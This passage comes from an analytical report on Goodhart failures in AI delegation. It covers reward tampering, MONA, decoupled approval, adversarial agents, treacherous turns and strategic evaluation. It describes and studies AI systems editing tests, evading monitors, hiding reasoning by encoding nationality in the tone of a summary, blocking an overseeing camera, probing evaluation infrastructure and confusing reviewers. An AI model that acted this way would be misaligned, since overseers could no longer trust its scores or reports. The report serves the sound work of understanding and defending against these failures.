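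The weakest delegate needs 2 hours for the first bug, 4 for the second, and so on up to 20 for the tenth. The middle delegate works twice as fast, and the strongest four times as fast. Editing the tests raises the pass rate to 100% at once, but a delegate must first find the files and get around the permissions.

| Delegate | Net gain from fixing | Hours needed to edit | Net gain from editing | What it does | Real orders right |
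|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 25 | Can't do it | None | Fixes five bugs | 89% |
| Middle | 55 | 60 | 50 | Fixes all ten | 93% |
| Strongest | 82.5 | 5 | 105 | Edits the tests | 85% |

The last two delegates both report a pass rate of 100%. The strongest is also the best at fixing bugs, but it stops fixing them because the time needed for editing fell faster than the time needed for fixing. If better permissions had kept editing at 30 hours, the strongest delegate would have gained only 80 by editing and would have fixed the program instead.

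*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the same kind of choice with an imperfect monitor. Suppose the company fines the delegate 200 hours whenever it catches an edit. If it catches 20% of edits, editing is worth 65 to the strongest delegate, which therefore fixes the bugs instead. If further training teaches the delegate to evade the monitor and the detection rate falls to 5%, editing is worth 95 and the delegate starts editing again. The two options are worth the same at a detection rate of about 11%.

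Baum argues that when violations are rewarded like this, training favours a delegate that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what the people who wrote them wanted. More training can then make a system less safe, and a better monitor only prolongs the contest between monitor and delegate. Separate training in good conduct wouldn't solve the problem either, since a delegate that can tell such training from ordinary work can learn to follow the rules only during that training. This is an argument about incentives, so it doesn't establish how often trained systems behave this way.

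### An example from training

When Garrabrant wrote *Goodhart Taxonomy* in 2017, he could not think of a good AI example of causal failure. He explained that most AI systems did not act in environments where it could arise, and those that did could easily avoid it.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an example from a training run, in which a penalty meant to reduce shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut tends to cause the model to write about it, so mentions are normally a useful sign of shortcuts. But penalizing mentions doesn't act on the shortcuts that cause them.

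Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so a developer who counted them would have seen a large improvement. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

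In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That is decent evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the other run, though the run was small and not part of training any production model. The model need not have intended to hide anything, because training penalized certain words and so led it to use them less.

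### Better causal models

*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends using statistical methods to work out the causal structure, and checking that the proxy causes the goal before acting on it. This is good advice for a delegate that treats the proxy as evidence. Suppose the delegate notices that programs with more comments get more orders right. It could add comments to a random half of 200 programs and compare the halves. If accuracy doesn't change, the delegate has learned that careful programmers write both more comments and better code, and it can work on something else. A more capable delegate will make fewer mistakes of this kind.

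The same skill makes a delegate more dangerous if it wants a high score. A good causal model of the pass rate includes the program, the expected answers, the comparison script, the output file and the employee who reads the report. A delegate that wants accurate programs will treat the last four as possible sources of error, while one that wants a high score will treat all five as ways to raise it, and can experiment to find which are easiest to use and least closely watched. A better causal model is one of the things that would cut the time for editing in the cost table from 60 hours to 5.

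The principal could instead use causal knowledge to design a measure that only real improvement would raise. Strategic classification is the study of decision rules when people can change in response to them, as loan applicants do when they learn what a bank looks for. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020), John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt distinguished improvement, which changes the quality the rule is meant to detect, from gaming, which changes only the outward signs of that quality. They proved that any procedure for designing rules that encourage improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem.

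The company's records show that programs with shorter functions are more accurate. Perhaps short functions prevent errors, or perhaps programmers tidy up only the programs that already work. If function length and accuracy are jointly normal, both explanations fit the records equally well. A bonus for short functions will improve accuracy only if the first explanation is true. Otherwise, programmers will split up bad code without making it more accurate. No method can reliably predict from the records alone whether the bonus will help.

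Good measures are still possible under the theorem. The company could shorten the functions in a random half of its programs to learn what effect this has. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that pay everyone the same, which nobody can game but which encourage nothing. But a principal that delegates to a more capable agent would need to know the causal effects of every way the agent might find to score highly, including ways the principal has never thought of.

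### Choosing without intervening

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests that the principal can avoid intervention by having the delegate only choose among existing options. For example, a company could let its staff write the programs, run the tests on a machine the delegate can't reach, and have the delegate pick from the results.

This gives up most of what a capable delegate could contribute. It also protects the company only if the options can't interfere with the tests. A program with access to the test machine can change its own result during the tests. If one candidate in 10,000 does this, a wide search will select it, just as it selects lookup tables.

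Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Training resembles selection because it makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but that behaviour includes actions in the world. A developer who never intervenes directly on the reward can therefore still end up with a system that intervenes on it constantly.

### Diagrams of reward tampering

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask which designs give an agent a reason to interfere with its reward. By reward tampering they mean inappropriately influencing the process that produces the reward, whether the program that computes it or the information that program receives. Editing the expected answers would count. They exclude gaming, such as writing a lookup table, where the agent exploits a badly chosen reward but leaves the process alone. One of their real-world examples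 is a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains, and forgot to eat and sleep.

Their method uses causal influence diagrams, in which squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. Solid arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence a variable only if that variable lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. This holds however capable the agent is, but such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists.

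They apply this to a small grid world. The designers want diamonds in a goal area, but the reward program initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the program. Two floor tiles also switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on them.

| Design | What the agent maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | The reward it will receive | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
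| Current reward, anticipating changes | Its present reward function, allowing for how later changes would alter its own behaviour | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | Its present reward function, as if that function would guide all its later actions | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended reward, with the user's corrections as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, if it knows the user is trustworthy, then collects diamonds |
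| Counterfactual reward | The reward function the user would have set if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The second and third designs develop Dewey's proposal that an agent judge plans by its current utility function. An agent that protects its reward function from tampering may also protect it from correction, and in the second design this preserves a mistake. The third design lets the user correct the mistake, but it also leaves the reward function unguarded against accidents.

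These results depend on three assumptions, which Everitt and colleagues say are easy to miss without a diagram. First, the reward function must not affect the world directly. If other people can read it, the agent may change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. Second, changes to the reward function must not reveal anything about how the world works, or an agent might tamper just to learn from the user's reaction. Third, the reward must depend only on the state of the world, not on what the reward function later becomes. The designs break these assumptions in slightly different ways, but the last two share another weakness. An agent that wants to know the intended reward may try to find out by undesirable means, such as forcefully interrogating the user.

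The analysis also covers only what the stated objective gives an agent reason to do. Everitt and colleagues set aside the problem that a network trained on that objective may learn to pursue a different one.

### Decoupled feedback

Another way to weaken the incentive is to use decoupled feedback, where information about one state comes from another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as MIRI explains, feedback about a state comes from that state, so a corrupt state can produce false feedback that makes it look good. Suppose the company runs the same program on four test servers. If a doctored server reports that the program passes every test, but the other three report pass rates of 70%, 71% and 72%, the company can see that something is wrong. The method fails if the delegate can doctor most of the servers.

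Decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, applies the idea to single actions. The delegate carries out one action while a person rates another, chosen independently. Suppose the delegate is equally likely to fix the program or tamper with the rating system. An honest rater gives fixing 6 out of 10 and tampering 1. When the delegate tampers, the system records a 10 regardless of what the person entered.

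If the person rates the action the delegate takes, fixing gets 6 and tampering gets 10, so the delegate learns to tamper. If the rated action is independent of the one taken, half of all ratings are false 10s, but fixing and tampering receive them equally often. Fixing then averages 8 and tampering 5.5, so the delegate learns to fix the program. As it tampers less, fewer ratings are false.

The protection depends on the tampering being indiscriminate. If the delegate can direct false ratings only to tampering, and already tampers 60% of the time, then tampering gets an average rating of 6.4, compared with 6 for fixing. A more capable delegate is more likely to manage this.

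### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, go after plans that take more than one step, in which an early action sets up a high reward later. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its immediate reward and with the later rewards it leads to. MONA credits it only with

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove, with the same kind of diagram that Everitt's group used, that a MONA agent has a reason to influence its current reward and approval but no reason to influence later ones.

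Their main experiment closely resembles the company's problem. A language model read a description of a programming task and wrote ten tests for it. A judge scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. The model then wrote a program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better. Both methods received the same scores from the judge. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

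In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application without naming the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet the monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality, because it conveyed the information through the tone of the summary. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 favourably. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality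 had little effect on its results.

This hiding has a different explanation from Google's. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still encoded the information instead of mentioning it. They suspect that it already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so a principal can't assume that removing a penalty will reveal hidden reasoning.

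The third experiment was a grid world in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a block into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it saw a block go in. If the agent first pushed one block in front of the camera, it could score with both blocks, which raised its total score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not. With noisier approval, agents needed to plan further ahead to do the task well, but at some planning horizon they still performed well without blocking the camera.

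MONA depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a scheme related to decoupled approval, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and the result served as approval for the first step. The trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy through the tone of its summary. Freezing the copy removed the model's incentive to cooperate with its future self, but the model still had an incentive to cooperate with the copy.

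The experiments are small, and the researchers built the loopholes into them, so they are good evidence about the mechanism but weaker evidence about large systems. MONA doesn't prevent failures that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a lookup table in its second step. The model also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about whether an action is wise. To use MONA, a developer has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge.

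The drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert players first took it for a blunder and later thought it brilliant. MONA agents can do better than imitation and may become superhuman, but a principal that delegates to get moves like Move 37 will probably be disappointed. For 2025 systems, Farquhar and colleagues advised more monitoring before resorting to MONA.

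### An arrow missing from the diagram

A proof that an agent has no incentive to tamper relies on a causal diagram, which may omit a path that the agent can use. Suppose the company locks its test files and concludes that no path leads from the delegate's actions to the expected answers. Its diagram omits a path through the staff, who revise the tests every month after reading the delegate's bug reports. The delegate can therefore raise its score by reporting sound tests as faulty.

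MIRI raises a similar worry about the agent's own beliefs. Even a Bayesian learner with the right theory of how to reason about interventions has little guarantee of choosing well unless the true environment is among its hypotheses, a condition called realizability. In the bug-report example, a delegate that wants accurate programs could accidentally do harm if none of its hypotheses includes the staff's habit of trusting its reports.

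Direct learning is especially vulnerable because the agent never observes the intended reward. It can't learn from experience how the user's corrections relate to that reward, so the designers have to specify the relationship in advance. They often assume that the user acts more or less rationally, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe corrections the agent has tampered with. If the designers specify the relationship incorrectly, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

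The counterfactual design avoids that specification, but it needs to predict what the user would have done under the safe policy. It may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under that policy. MONA has the considerable advantage of not needing a complete list of the ways to get a high reward, but it relies on an overseer who can judge each step. Judging becomes harder as the delegate's steps become harder to understand.

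### Is seizing the reward a fifth kind of failure?

MIRI observes that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked", whether it is a button, a box that issues rewards or a human brain. It leaves open whether this is one of the four kinds of Goodhart failure, a fifth kind, or something else.

An agent taking over its reward button fits the causal category well. The agent sets the measure without changing anything the button was supposed to respond to, which is how Manheim and Garrabrant define metric manipulation. The case also passes Garrabrant's test, because the failure would disappear if the agent could only choose among situations in which people press the button freely.

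An agent that seizes its button may not belong in this category, though, because it has made no mistake by its own standards, whereas the gardener who hands out umbrellas has misunderstood what causes rain. Manheim and Garrabrant would class a case with two such agents as adversarial failure, in which one agent, pursuing its own goal, can cause failure through any of the other three mechanisms.

A fifth category therefore seems unnecessary. Seizing the reward breaks the measure causally, and the delegate's motive is adversarial. The remedy depends more on the motive. Explaining what the tests are for would stop a delegate that edited them because it misunderstood them, but not one that wants a high pass rate. For the latter, the company would have to change what it rewards or keep the delegate away from the files.

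## Adversarial Goodhart: agents that work against the measure

A delegate that edits its tests to get a perfect score has a different goal from its principal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that agents with different goals usually need the same resources, so their interests conflict even if neither wants to harm the other.

### Campbell's law as a model

Donald Campbell, a social scientist, observed that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. Manheim and Garrabrant turn this into a model with two rounds of selection. The principal announces a measure. The agent then picks a measure of its own and selects with it before the principal selects:

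M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

R stands for the regulator, meaning the principal, and A for the agent. X is the error in the principal's measure. M_A alone would be an odd proxy for G_A, because it is high both when G_A and X are large and when they are both far below zero.

Suppose the company wants accurate programs, while its delegate wants programs that buy from a particular supplier. G_A is +1 for a program that favours the supplier and −1 for one that avoids it. The test error adds or subtracts one point at random, and true accuracy has a standard deviation of one point. The delegate discards every program for which M_A is negative. The remaining programs are those that favour the supplier and gained a point from test error, and those that avoid it and lost a point. There are equal numbers of each, so an auditor who inspects them will find no bias. The company then selects the top tenth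 by score, and 99% of those favour the supplier.

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) calls this "optimization theft" because the principal's own selection produces most of the effect. Its real-world example is an electricity market that sets output and prices by a known procedure. An owner can move those prices by strategically timing the maintenance of plants and power lines, as Enron did legally.

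In the supplier example, the company still gets programs as accurate as before. But if errors vary in size, the delegate also gains by keeping the options with the largest errors, which makes the measure noisier and the company's choice worse.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that G_A and M_A are uncorrelated over all states if X is normal. That is true only if X also averages zero. When G_A and X are independent,

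Cov(G_A, M_A) = E[G_A² X] − E[G_A] × E[G_A X] = Var(G_A) × E[X].

The correction affects what an auditor could detect. If 70% of the programs had lucky errors, 70% of the programs the delegate kept would favour the supplier, and somebody might notice. If the errors average zero, there is nothing to notice until the principal selects. Selecting high scores raises the average error among the selected options and makes the covariance between G_A and M_A positive. The harder the principal selects, the better the agent's measure works for the agent. With G_R, G_A and X independent and each normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the correlation between G_A and M_A is 0 over all options, 0.56 in the top half by the principal's score, 0.85 in the top tenth and 0.93 in the top 1%.

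An adversary can also do damage just by adding noise. In another of Manheim's models, the opponent wants the opposite of what its victim wants and steers the victim toward options that are hard to measure. Suppose true value has variance 1 and the victim takes the best-scoring of 100 options. If the opponent raises the standard deviation of the measurement error from 1 to 3, the winning score rises from 3.55 to 7.93, while the true value of the chosen option drops from 1.77 to 0.79.

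### Cobra effects

In the Campbell model, the agent has its own goal and the principal offers it no reward. A cobra effect begins when the principal rewards the agent for the measure, which adds M_R to the agent's original goal. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began farming cobras to collect the money.

Suppose the bounty is 10 rupees per cobra, and it costs 12 rupees to hunt a wild one and 4 to breed one. Before the bounty, nobody has a reason to breed cobras. With the bounty, a breeder makes 6 rupees on each one, while a hunter would lose 2.

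In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect, the agent finds and changes a cause of the measure that the principal overlooked or assumed was fixed, such as cobra breeding. This is metric manipulation by someone other than the principal. In the non-causal version, the agent selects more aggressively for a high score without changing what causes it. A programmer paid by pass rate might write 100 programs and submit the one that happens to pass the most tests.

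Cancelling the bounty takes away the reason to breed cobras, but cancelling the company's reward would not stop the delegate from favouring a supplier, because the delegate was never pursuing that reward.

### Is "adversarial" a category at all?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is much broader than the other three and of a different type. Regressional and extremal failure, and perhaps causal failure, have statistical definitions, whereas adversarial failure depends on there being a second agent. Because the definitions use such different terms, it is hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every Goodhart failure.

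The post more or less accepts the mixture as the best anyone can do, but suggests dividing the category further, into rewards that are highest in the wrong place and rewards that are highest in the right place but fall at some point on the way there. Suppose a tax takes 10% of incomes up to $50,000 and 15% of the whole of any larger income. Someone who earns $50,000 keeps $45,000, and someone who earns $51,000 keeps $43,350, so a small raise is worth refusing even though large incomes still leave the most after tax. The post leaves open whether an AI that seizes its reward channel belongs with executives who inflate earnings reports to get bonuses.

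In a comment on the post, Manheim concedes that the adversarial category was less clear than the others. He adds that his 2019 paper treats every failure among several agents as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. This seems right, and it fits the case of the seized reward button, where "adversarial" describes only the motive.

The motive still deserves its own label because it affects how much a repair helps. Unlike a broken wind gauge, an adversarial agent can respond to a repair by looking for a new way to mislead.

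### Where adversaries come from

Some adversaries are outsiders. Manheim's examples include traders who place orders they intend to cancel, sellers who post false reviews, and intruders who alter the labels a system learns from. Hiding true evidence can also work, as when investors keep their trades private. Manheim expects simple agents to lose to agents with more accurate models of them. Against outsiders, a principal may be better off with a capable delegate that shares its goal, since the delegate will be harder to fool than the principal.

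The agent given the task can also be the adversary. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model that was given an impossible, misconfigured test and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the evaluation's infrastructure.

The third source is the search itself. A wide enough search through programs will include some that pursue goals of their own, even if nobody put them there. Researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer if the search produces it. If a program can infer that it is a candidate and that the search keeps high scorers, scoring well helps it achieve almost any goal it might have.

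Garrabrant gives the example of searching for a plan to reach Mars. An adversary within the search might propose building a superintelligence that gets you to Mars and also kills you. He sees the same danger in the universal prior, an idealized method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. Some hypotheses might be adversaries that predict well for a while to influence people who come to rely on them.

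| | What the principal wants | What the principal can check | What the adversary wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system in training | It does what people want forever | It does what people want while it is too weak to take over | Its own plans for the universe |
| Hypothesis in the universal prior | It predicts well forever | It has predicted well so far | To manipulate the world with later predictions |

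### Why the failure stays hidden

The first row of the table is Garrabrant's reading of the treacherous turn, Nick Bostrom's term for an AI cooperating while it is weak and stopping once it is strong. Suppose cooperation is worth 10 to the delegate, and an attempt to seize control is worth 1,000 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The delegate will cooperate as long as its chance of success is below 1%. It behaves equally well at 0.1% and at 0.9%, so a principal who plots behaviour against capability will see no change until the chance passes 1%.

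An extremal failure stays hidden because a weak search rarely reaches the bad region. An adversarial failure can stay hidden because the adversary is present during the tests and has a reason to pass them. Both reasons apply when the search itself produces the adversary. A small search may not contain any program sophisticated enough to detect that it is being tested, and a program that can detect this has a reason to pass.

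More testing helps less than you might hope. Suppose you need a program that prints only 1s, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and you can watch the output but can't read the code. Some programs print 1s for a very long time before their first 0. The longest such wait among programs of a given length is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. You would have to watch a program for at least that long to be certain from its output alone that it never prints a 0. Short programs are easier to trust because they have less room for a hidden exception, but a program useful enough to delegate work to isn't short.

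Average performance is also a poor guide when a program can choose where its errors fall. Say the company handles 10,000 orders worth $1 million in total, and the largest is worth $200,000. A program that gets one order wrong is 99.99% accurate whichever order it is, but the error puts $100 at risk on average if the order is random and $200,000 if the program chooses the largest.

### A weak grader and a hostile one

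An informal test from 2024 offers early evidence of how much worse an adversarial measure is than a merely poor one. The researcher had language models write solutions to problems from MATH, a standard set of math problems. A classifier built on a weak model was trained to distinguish reasoning that reached right answers from reasoning that didn't, then used to pick the solution it rated highest out of n. As n grew, the share of correct picks often rose and then fell.

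For the hostile version, the researcher picked the solution with the highest value of

(1 − ε) × R_weak − ε × R_strong,

where R_weak is the weak classifier's score and R_strong comes from a classifier built on a much better mathematical model. When ε is small, this grader mostly agrees with the weak one, but it settles close calls by choosing the solution it believes is worse. Correctness fell steeply as soon as ε rose above zero, well before R_weak showed much change.

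A hostile grader can do hidden damage while barely lowering the weak score. Suppose the weak score and the part of quality it doesn't measure are independent, each normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the grader gives them weights of 0.9 and −0.1. The solution it ranks highest out of 100 then has an average weak score of 2.49, instead of the 2.51 from selecting on the weak score alone. Nobody would notice that difference, but the solution's unmeasured quality is 0.28 standard deviations below average. With a million solutions, the hidden loss nearly doubles to 0.54 standard deviations, while the weak score is 4.83 instead of 4.86, still a drop of only about 0.6%.

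The researcher acknowledged that picking the best of n isn't training and that someone had to make the grader hostile by hand. A hostile author of solutions is a more realistic threat than a hostile grader, but it probably has a harder job, because it must write reasoning that is subtly wrong. The test is best taken as a demonstration that a knowledgeable saboteur can do a lot of harm within a weaker judge's margin of error.

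### Keeping the measure secret

The obvious defence is to hide the measure from the agent. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, lists secrecy as one of four strategies, along with randomizing the measure, using several at once, and choosing the measure after the work is done. He also warns that secrecy reduces fairness and trust, because people can't tell what others expect of them. Hiding the measure also makes a delegate worse at its job if it uses the measure as evidence about the goal.

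Keeping a rule secret can backfire even against ordinary people. *Strategic Classification* (2015) notes that institutions, especially in credit scoring, often cite gaming as a reason to hide their rules, and proposes publishing a rule that allows for gaming instead. Suppose a bank wants to lend to everyone with a true score of at least 70, and applicants can inflate their scores by up to 5 points. If the bank publishes a cutoff of 75, exactly the applicants it wants can reach it. If it hides the cutoff, an applicant with a true score of 72 may guess that it is 74, inflate their score only that far, and be denied the loan.

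*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) calls the extra error from hiding such a rule the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which it is positive, so that the decision-maker should publish the rule. When decisions repeat, people can also learn from old rules, as college applicants do from last year's cutoffs. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who respond to a weighted average of past rules, with older rules discounted by a factor γ each round. Hiding the current rule can then multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), or ten when γ is 0.9.

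Publication is still unsafe against a stronger agent. The bank's cutoff of 75 works only because the bank knows how much applicants can inflate their scores. If some applicants can add 20 points, the bank will lend to people with a true score of 55.

Randomizing has a similar weakness. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) proves that the best random mixture of rules is never worse than the best fixed rule. In practice, mixing two decision trees could beat the best single tree, but only when gaming was moderately difficult, and adding more trees helped little.

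An invented example shows where such a range can come from. Passing is worth 10 to the agent, and gaming a test takes effort c, measured in the same units. If the agent knows which test it will face, it games whenever c is below 10. If the principal flips a coin to choose between two tests, gaming one of them works only half the time and gaming both takes 2c, so the agent games only when c is below 5. The coin flip therefore helps when c is between 5 and 10. A more capable agent has a lower c, and once c is below 5 the coin flip makes no difference.

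*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the version of this problem that AI developers face. An evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter to society, and a developer trains its model to score well. If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If the evaluator keeps the tasks private and draws one at random, the developer's best response is to improve the model on every task it thinks might come up, possibly including some the evaluator doesn't know about.

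The protection leaks away with use. Truong and colleagues prove that after t rounds with k tasks in each, society's loss is at most

4B × kt / (kt + F),

where F is the number of tasks that exist and B is the largest possible gap between two models on any task. With 10,000 tasks and 100 in each round, the limit is about 0.36B after ten rounds. After 34 rounds it exceeds B and no longer guarantees anything. Drawing fewer tasks slows the leak but makes the scores noisier. The evaluator can recover in the long run if it keeps finding and adding tasks it had missed.

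The developer in that model games the evaluation only by choosing what to get better at. A delegate that can tell tests from real work can game it without knowing what the tests contain, so keeping the contents secret may not be enough. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, since overtaken by newer models, correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

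*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems* argues that when one AI system judges another, the chance of an exploit depends on how much computing power the judged system has and how much it knows about the judge. That knowledge can range from a rough idea of the judge's likely methods to full access to its code and weights. The paper concludes that keeping these details secret is not a reliable defense. Secrecy can delay an exploit when the delegate learns slowly, but a more capable delegate learns faster.

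### A simple proxy, optimized very hard

Garrabrant's other suggestion is that the principal choose a proxy so simple, and optimize it so hard, that adversaries have little or no control over which option wins. This contradicts the advice for the extremal case. He stresses that it is "not a good plan" but says it is all he has.

In the Mars example, the proxy would be to arrive as soon as possible. Suppose an honest plan takes 300 days and the same plan with an adversary's additions takes 301. A search for any plan under 310 days might return either one, while a search for the fastest plan returns the honest one. Any slack in the selection gives an adversary room to make such additions. Manheim similarly argues that quantilizers and other methods that settle for a good enough score can keep your own agent from exploiting others but don't protect it from being exploited.

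This has two problems. First, it works only if the additions lower the plan's score on the proxy. If building a superintelligence turned out to be the quickest way to Mars, the hardest search would be the most likely to choose it. Second, as Garrabrant himself points out, the fastest plan will probably involve accelerations no human can survive and nanobots that never switch off, so "Extremal Goodhart will still kill you". Mild optimization leaves room for adversaries, hard optimization leads to extremal failure, and I know of no level in between that avoids both.

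### Wearing down the evaluation

So far the principal's measure has stayed as good as it was when the principal chose it, apart from what leaks out. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an agent that can make the measure worse. In what they call the Goodhart regime, the agent takes the evaluation as given and moves effort from unmeasured qualities to measured ones. In the Campbell regime, it also puts effort into making its work harder to evaluate. It does this by producing long, intricate work that the evaluator can't judge accurately, not by tampering with the evaluator's code.

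Their results for the first regime are theorems, and they already favour the agent. The theorems assume that each tool an agent uses adds something to check, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools add something more. If every tool and every pair adds one item, 10 tools give 55 items to check and 100 tools give 5,050. An evaluator that can make five checks per tool covers 91% of the items for 10 tools and 10% for 100 tools.

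The paper's account of the second regime is explicitly a conjecture. The paper suggests that an agent below some threshold of capability puts all its effort into real work. Above that threshold, the agent spends some effort degrading the evaluation, and the principal's improvements may no longer keep up.

Suppose e hours of honest work earn the delegate 10√e points and give the company the same amount of value. Each hour spent making the work confusing earns the delegate one more point, because reviewers miss flaws, but reduces the company's value by half a point. The 25th hour of honest work earns about one point and each later hour earns less, so after 25 hours the delegate switches to making the work confusing.

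| Hours the delegate can put in | Honest work | Confusing the reviewers | Value to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0 | 40 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 45 | 25 | 20 | 40 |
| 65 | 25 | 40 | 30 |

Wang and Huang use the term "capability trap" for the range in which more capability makes things worse, and they offer it as an economic account of the treacherous turn. In Garrabrant's account the adversary has been waiting for its chance, but in theirs it needn't plan anything in advance, because its goal stays the same and only the relative payoffs change.

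The conjecture depends on two things they haven't proved. One is that evaluation never gets more effective as the agent gets more capable. They argue that complex work is harder to judge, which is plausible, but a more capable agent might also explain itself better. The other is that honest work brings diminishing returns and confusion doesn't, which is why the table has a threshold. If reviewers rejected everything they couldn't follow, confusion would earn nothing and the threshold would disappear, but the company would also lose some good work.

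### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that much of this trouble comes from an avoidable design in which one part of a system proposes plans, another part grades them, and the proposer aims only for high grades. Such a proposer ends up searching for the grader's mistakes, because the highest-graded plan in a huge space of plans is very likely to be one that fools the grader. Making the grader smarter doesn't fix the design. Turner thinks judging a plan is no longer easier than inventing one when the inventor knows how the judge works and aims at its weak points. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against a proposer of similar intelligence.

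He compares a child who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well with one who wants to work hard and behave well. As the first child gets cleverer, he studies his mother's judgment, finds its flaws and uses them. The second has no reason to, because a plan that fools his mother involves no hard work. Most people resemble the second child. They think of two or three plans and ask which seems best, but don't look for a plan that would trick them into approving it.

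Turner does not object to using grades during training, because a reward can shape a system's objective without becoming that objective. In this report's terms, he wants a delegate that pursues the goal and never treats the grade as a target.

One critic replied that this moves the difficulty without reducing it. Suppose the trainer wants a system that values diamonds, but once mistakenly rewards it for a picture of diamonds. The system may come to value pictures, and it will then pursue them with all its intelligence, with no grader involved. Turner answers that values don't need to be perfect in the way a grader does. A person whose love for their mother is imperfect still treats her well, whereas a single badly overrated plan is enough to ruin a search for the highest grade. I don't think this answers the critic, whose example is about values that are wrong in kind.

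Another critic pointed out that people, who supposedly don't search for ways to fool themselves, still invent cults and fall for them. Turner accepted some of this criticism. He also granted that others can deceive the second child, so his proposal doesn't protect against outsiders.

I find his narrower claim persuasive: a principal shouldn't deliberately build a delegate that wants high grades and then rely on the grader to resist manipulation, because that design creates an unnecessary adversary. But the principal still has to find out whether its delegate wants high grades, and early on, a delegate that does behaves much like one that doesn't.

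## Experiments on whether stronger optimizers do worse by the goal

Experiments could test Demski and Garrabrant's rough ordering of the four failures. According to MIRI's web version, the failures "tend to start appearing at successively higher levels of optimization power", first regressional, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A principal who has dealt with the early ones may therefore still face the later ones.

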